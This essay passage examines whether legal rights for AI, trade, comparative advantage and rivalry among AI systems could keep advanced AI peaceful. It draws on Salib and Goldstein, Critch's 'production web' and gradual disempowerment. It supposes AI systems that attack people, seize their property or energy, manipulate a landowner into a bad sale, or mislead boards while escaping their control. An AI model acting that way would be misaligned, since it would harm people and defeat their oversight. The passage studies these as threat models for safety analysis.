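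Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time and rely on a court to enforce the deal. In their model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could get from a successful attack.

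That sum counts a trade in the distant future as equal to one today. If future trades are discounted, sometimes no number of them would be enough, though Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more were needed. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. A trade a year away must then be worth at least 80 per cent of a trade today if the two sides trade daily, or 97 per cent if they trade weekly. Even a small risk that a new government would cancel the rights could therefore undermine the peace, unless each trade were worth much more than 3.

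Each side also has to trust the other, because if either expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Suppose lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side. A side then does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to about 17 per cent if peace is worth 10,000 and rises to 91 per cent if it is worth 5,100. This is a good argument for granting the rights early, as Salib and Goldstein recommend, so that AI systems see people honour contracts before any of them is strong enough to attack. But early rights would be harder to withdraw if they turned out to be a mistake.

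There is some evidence that trade makes human groups more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the groups had similar abilities, and neither could easily do without the other's labour.

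The proposed rights could also make AI systems more dangerous, since a system could spend its earnings on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would not give systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without restriction or have full privacy. They would also impose duties, such as telling regulators how a system uses its computing power. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if the system had not yet done any harm. They accept that none of this would restrain a system that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

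Their model treats all AI systems as a single player, so it covers peace between people and AI but not rivalry among AI systems. With ten systems, each might receive only a tenth of the gains from trade with people. A system that could seize people's property without starting a wider war would keep what it took, while the other nine bore most of the loss in trade.

### Conquered traders and orangutans

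Colonial history is a reason to be wary of relying on rivalry among the powerful for protection. European states fought one another repeatedly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas between them. Many of the peoples they colonised had traded with them, signed treaties or joined one power against another. A ruler who expected the law that kept some peace among Europeans to protect his own people too would have been badly wrong. Competition for territory was part of the reason the Europeans conquered these peoples.

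The comparison is unfair in one respect. People are building the AI systems and writing the laws those systems will start under, whereas colonised peoples had no such control over Europe. This control is a large advantage, but it lasts only while people can enforce the laws.

Trade can also fail to protect a group within one country. Salib and Goldstein mention that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of wealthy merchants with Jewish ancestry. The seizures seriously damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition kept the property while the whole country bore the loss. The king and nobles could do little to stop it. A single AI system that seizes human property could be in much the same position as the Inquisition.

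Even a lasting peace might leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI side would instead win 95 per cent of the time and the war would destroy only 2 per cent of resources, the AI side could expect 93.1 per cent from fighting. People could then keep at most 6.9 per cent in any peace it would accept, and they would still prefer that to the 4.9 per cent they could expect from war.

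A harsher objection is that people might have nothing that advanced AI systems want to buy, and could lose whatever the rules allowed others to take. Orangutans offer a comparison. They can do some things that people can't, but voluntary exchange, which has been very good for humans, has done nothing for them because they are unable to take part in it.

Unlike orangutans, however, people can own land and go to court. A woman who owns the site where an AI system wants to build a data centre can charge rent even if her labour is worth nothing to it. But she has to bargain well, and people make predictable mistakes. A persuasive system might convince her to sell the site for far less than it is worth to her. She would have agreed to the sale, so a rule that forbids only force and fraud might not help. A rule against bad bargains would have to state what is good for her, which is the same kind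 of specification that makes proofs of alignment so hard.

Competition would help most here because a rival could warn her. If another system wanted the site, it would gain by telling her that the first offer was too low. But if all the bidders did better when people sold cheaply, she might get no warning.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Salib and Goldstein think people may be able to sell their labour even to AI systems that are better at every task. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of legal work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, because she gives up less to prepare one.

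In the same way, an AI system whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers. It could direct repair robots itself, but that would use chips that could otherwise search for primes. The system could copy itself, but every copy would also need chips.

This argument shows that both sides can gain from a trade, but not that people will earn a living wage. An AI system will pay no more for an hour of human work than the value of the chip time it would need to do that work itself. Suppose a repair takes a person an hour and would take the system six minutes of chip time. If an hour on the chip is worth £200 in other uses, the system will pay up to £20, ignoring the cost of the robot it would need for the repair. If better software cuts the six minutes to 36 seconds, the limit falls to £2. Both sides could still gain from a trade at £1.50, but nobody could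 live on that wage.

The limit could also rise. If an hour on the chip came to be worth £5,000, the system would pay up to £50 for the same repair, even with the better software. Salib and Goldstein expect more capable systems to have more valuable things to do with their chips, and think people could become very rich by freeing those chips for other work. But for that to happen, the value of chip time has to rise faster than the amount of it the systems need for human jobs falls, and nobody knows whether it will.

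People also need food, land and energy to stay alive. If AI systems are short of chips, people don't compete with them for the scarce resource. But if the systems are short of energy, keeping people alive uses energy they need, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system might then do better to take the energy and let people starve. Comparative advantage explains why two parties with secure property would trade, but not why the stronger party would respect that property when it could gain more by taking it.

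People with land or shares might live well without working. Everyone else would depend on governments to tax AI-run businesses and share out the money, so it matters whether governments would still have the power and motive to do so.

### Harm without a single culprit

In some accounts, people lose control even though no AI system attacks them and no group of systems conspires against them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" that begins with software for managing companies. Companies that use it make faster and better deals, so others have to adopt it or fall behind. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another and replace their human staff. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to persuade a court that consumers have been harmed.

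In one version of the story, regulators try to keep up, but countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax their own rules or lose influence. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch varies the details to show that they matter little. Whether companies automate managers or engineers first, the ending is the same. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, she soon catches up, and the group arrives no matter who is leading. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one person away. Likewise, shutting down one company or aligning one AI system would leave the competitive pressure in place, and another company would take over the same role.

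This directly challenges using competition for safety, because competition causes the harm. Sanctions would also be hard to apply, since no single company's action would be enough to cause the disaster. A designer could charge every company for the water it used, as a toll can reduce congestion, but a country that refused to charge would attract more business.

Critics replied that the AI managers in these stories were misaligned in the ordinary sense. A manager that served its shareholders would warn them about what was coming and work as hard to secure their drinking water as to build factories. A company can produce as efficiently as possible and still give the proceeds to people.

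Critch answered that boards could give up control one step at a time. Each board finds that regular meetings with its AI manager slow the company down, so it tells the manager to act without them. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only slow one. The critics didn't see this as a new kind of problem, because they considered it a central example of misalignment when a manager keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. They added that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. With honest AI advisers to warn them, those governments could force companies to slow down, much as they have so far avoided nuclear war.

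The critics seem right that a disaster on this scale would be unlikely if the managers were well aligned. But anyone who wants competition to *replace* alignment can't use that reply, because it depends on each board having a manager that will tell the board the truth. The reply supports the weaker claim that competition is safer among systems that are already mostly aligned.

The two sides also disagree about how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Suppose two groups of companies begin with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its returns on people and grows by 9 per cent. After a century, the second group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to about 29 per cent, but the group is more than 5,000 times as rich as when it began. People who depend on it would be very well off as long as their property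 was secure. They would be in danger if the first group could turn its larger share into military power and take the rest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument to governments and culture. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of this work, people could still vote, but a government that ignored them would have less to lose. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in another, for example when companies enriched by automation lobbied for laws that favoured more of it. People could lose influence in this way without any AI system breaking a law or seeking power.

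Aligned AI assistants could also help here by showing people what they were losing and helping them organise. Governments that live on oil revenue suggest that dependence on taxpayers isn't the only thing that makes a government serve its citizens. Norway still serves its citizens well, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. That suggests people should secure their political and property rights while governments still need them, rather than count on winning those rights later.

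### How close the rivals have to be

A balance of power needs several AI systems of roughly equal strength. Several serious competitors exist today, but this might not last. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI system with general human-level ability might be the only one that matters for a time. Its copies could act as one if they shared goals, and its success could draw investment away from rivals.

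How much a lead matters depends on how fast the systems are improving. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If the amount of useful work a system can do doubles every year, the leader can do about 1.4 times as much as the rival. If it doubles every two months, the leader can do eight times as much, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. A lead that is harmless today could therefore become decisive if AI systems greatly sped up their own development, even if the rival stayed the same number of months behind. Models that anyone can download would limit the gap only if they stayed close to the best private ones and their users had enough chips to run them.

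A large lead would weaken most of the mechanisms at once:

- The theorem about competing advisers no longer applies if only the leader can diagnose a disease, because an honest rival can't win the patient by diagnosing it correctly.
- In debate, a much weaker challenger may not find the flaw in the leader's argument. The leader could debate a copy of itself, but the copy might share its goals.
- Fines are unlikely to deter a system that could take over the institution, because the violation is worth everything the institution controls.

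Weaker systems could still unite against the leader if they acted in time. Suppose ten systems start out equal, and one begins to double its strength every month while the others stand still. It would be stronger than the other nine combined in a little over three months. The nine would have that long to notice the change, agree on what it meant and stop the leader.

Rivals might also act too soon. A system that expects a rival to overpower it next month has a reason to attack this month, while it can still win, and so does a nuclear-armed government in the same position. Even a mistaken belief that a rival is close to a breakthrough is enough to start a war. Each rival would be safer if it could check how much computing power the others were using, but companies and governments have strong reasons to keep that secret.
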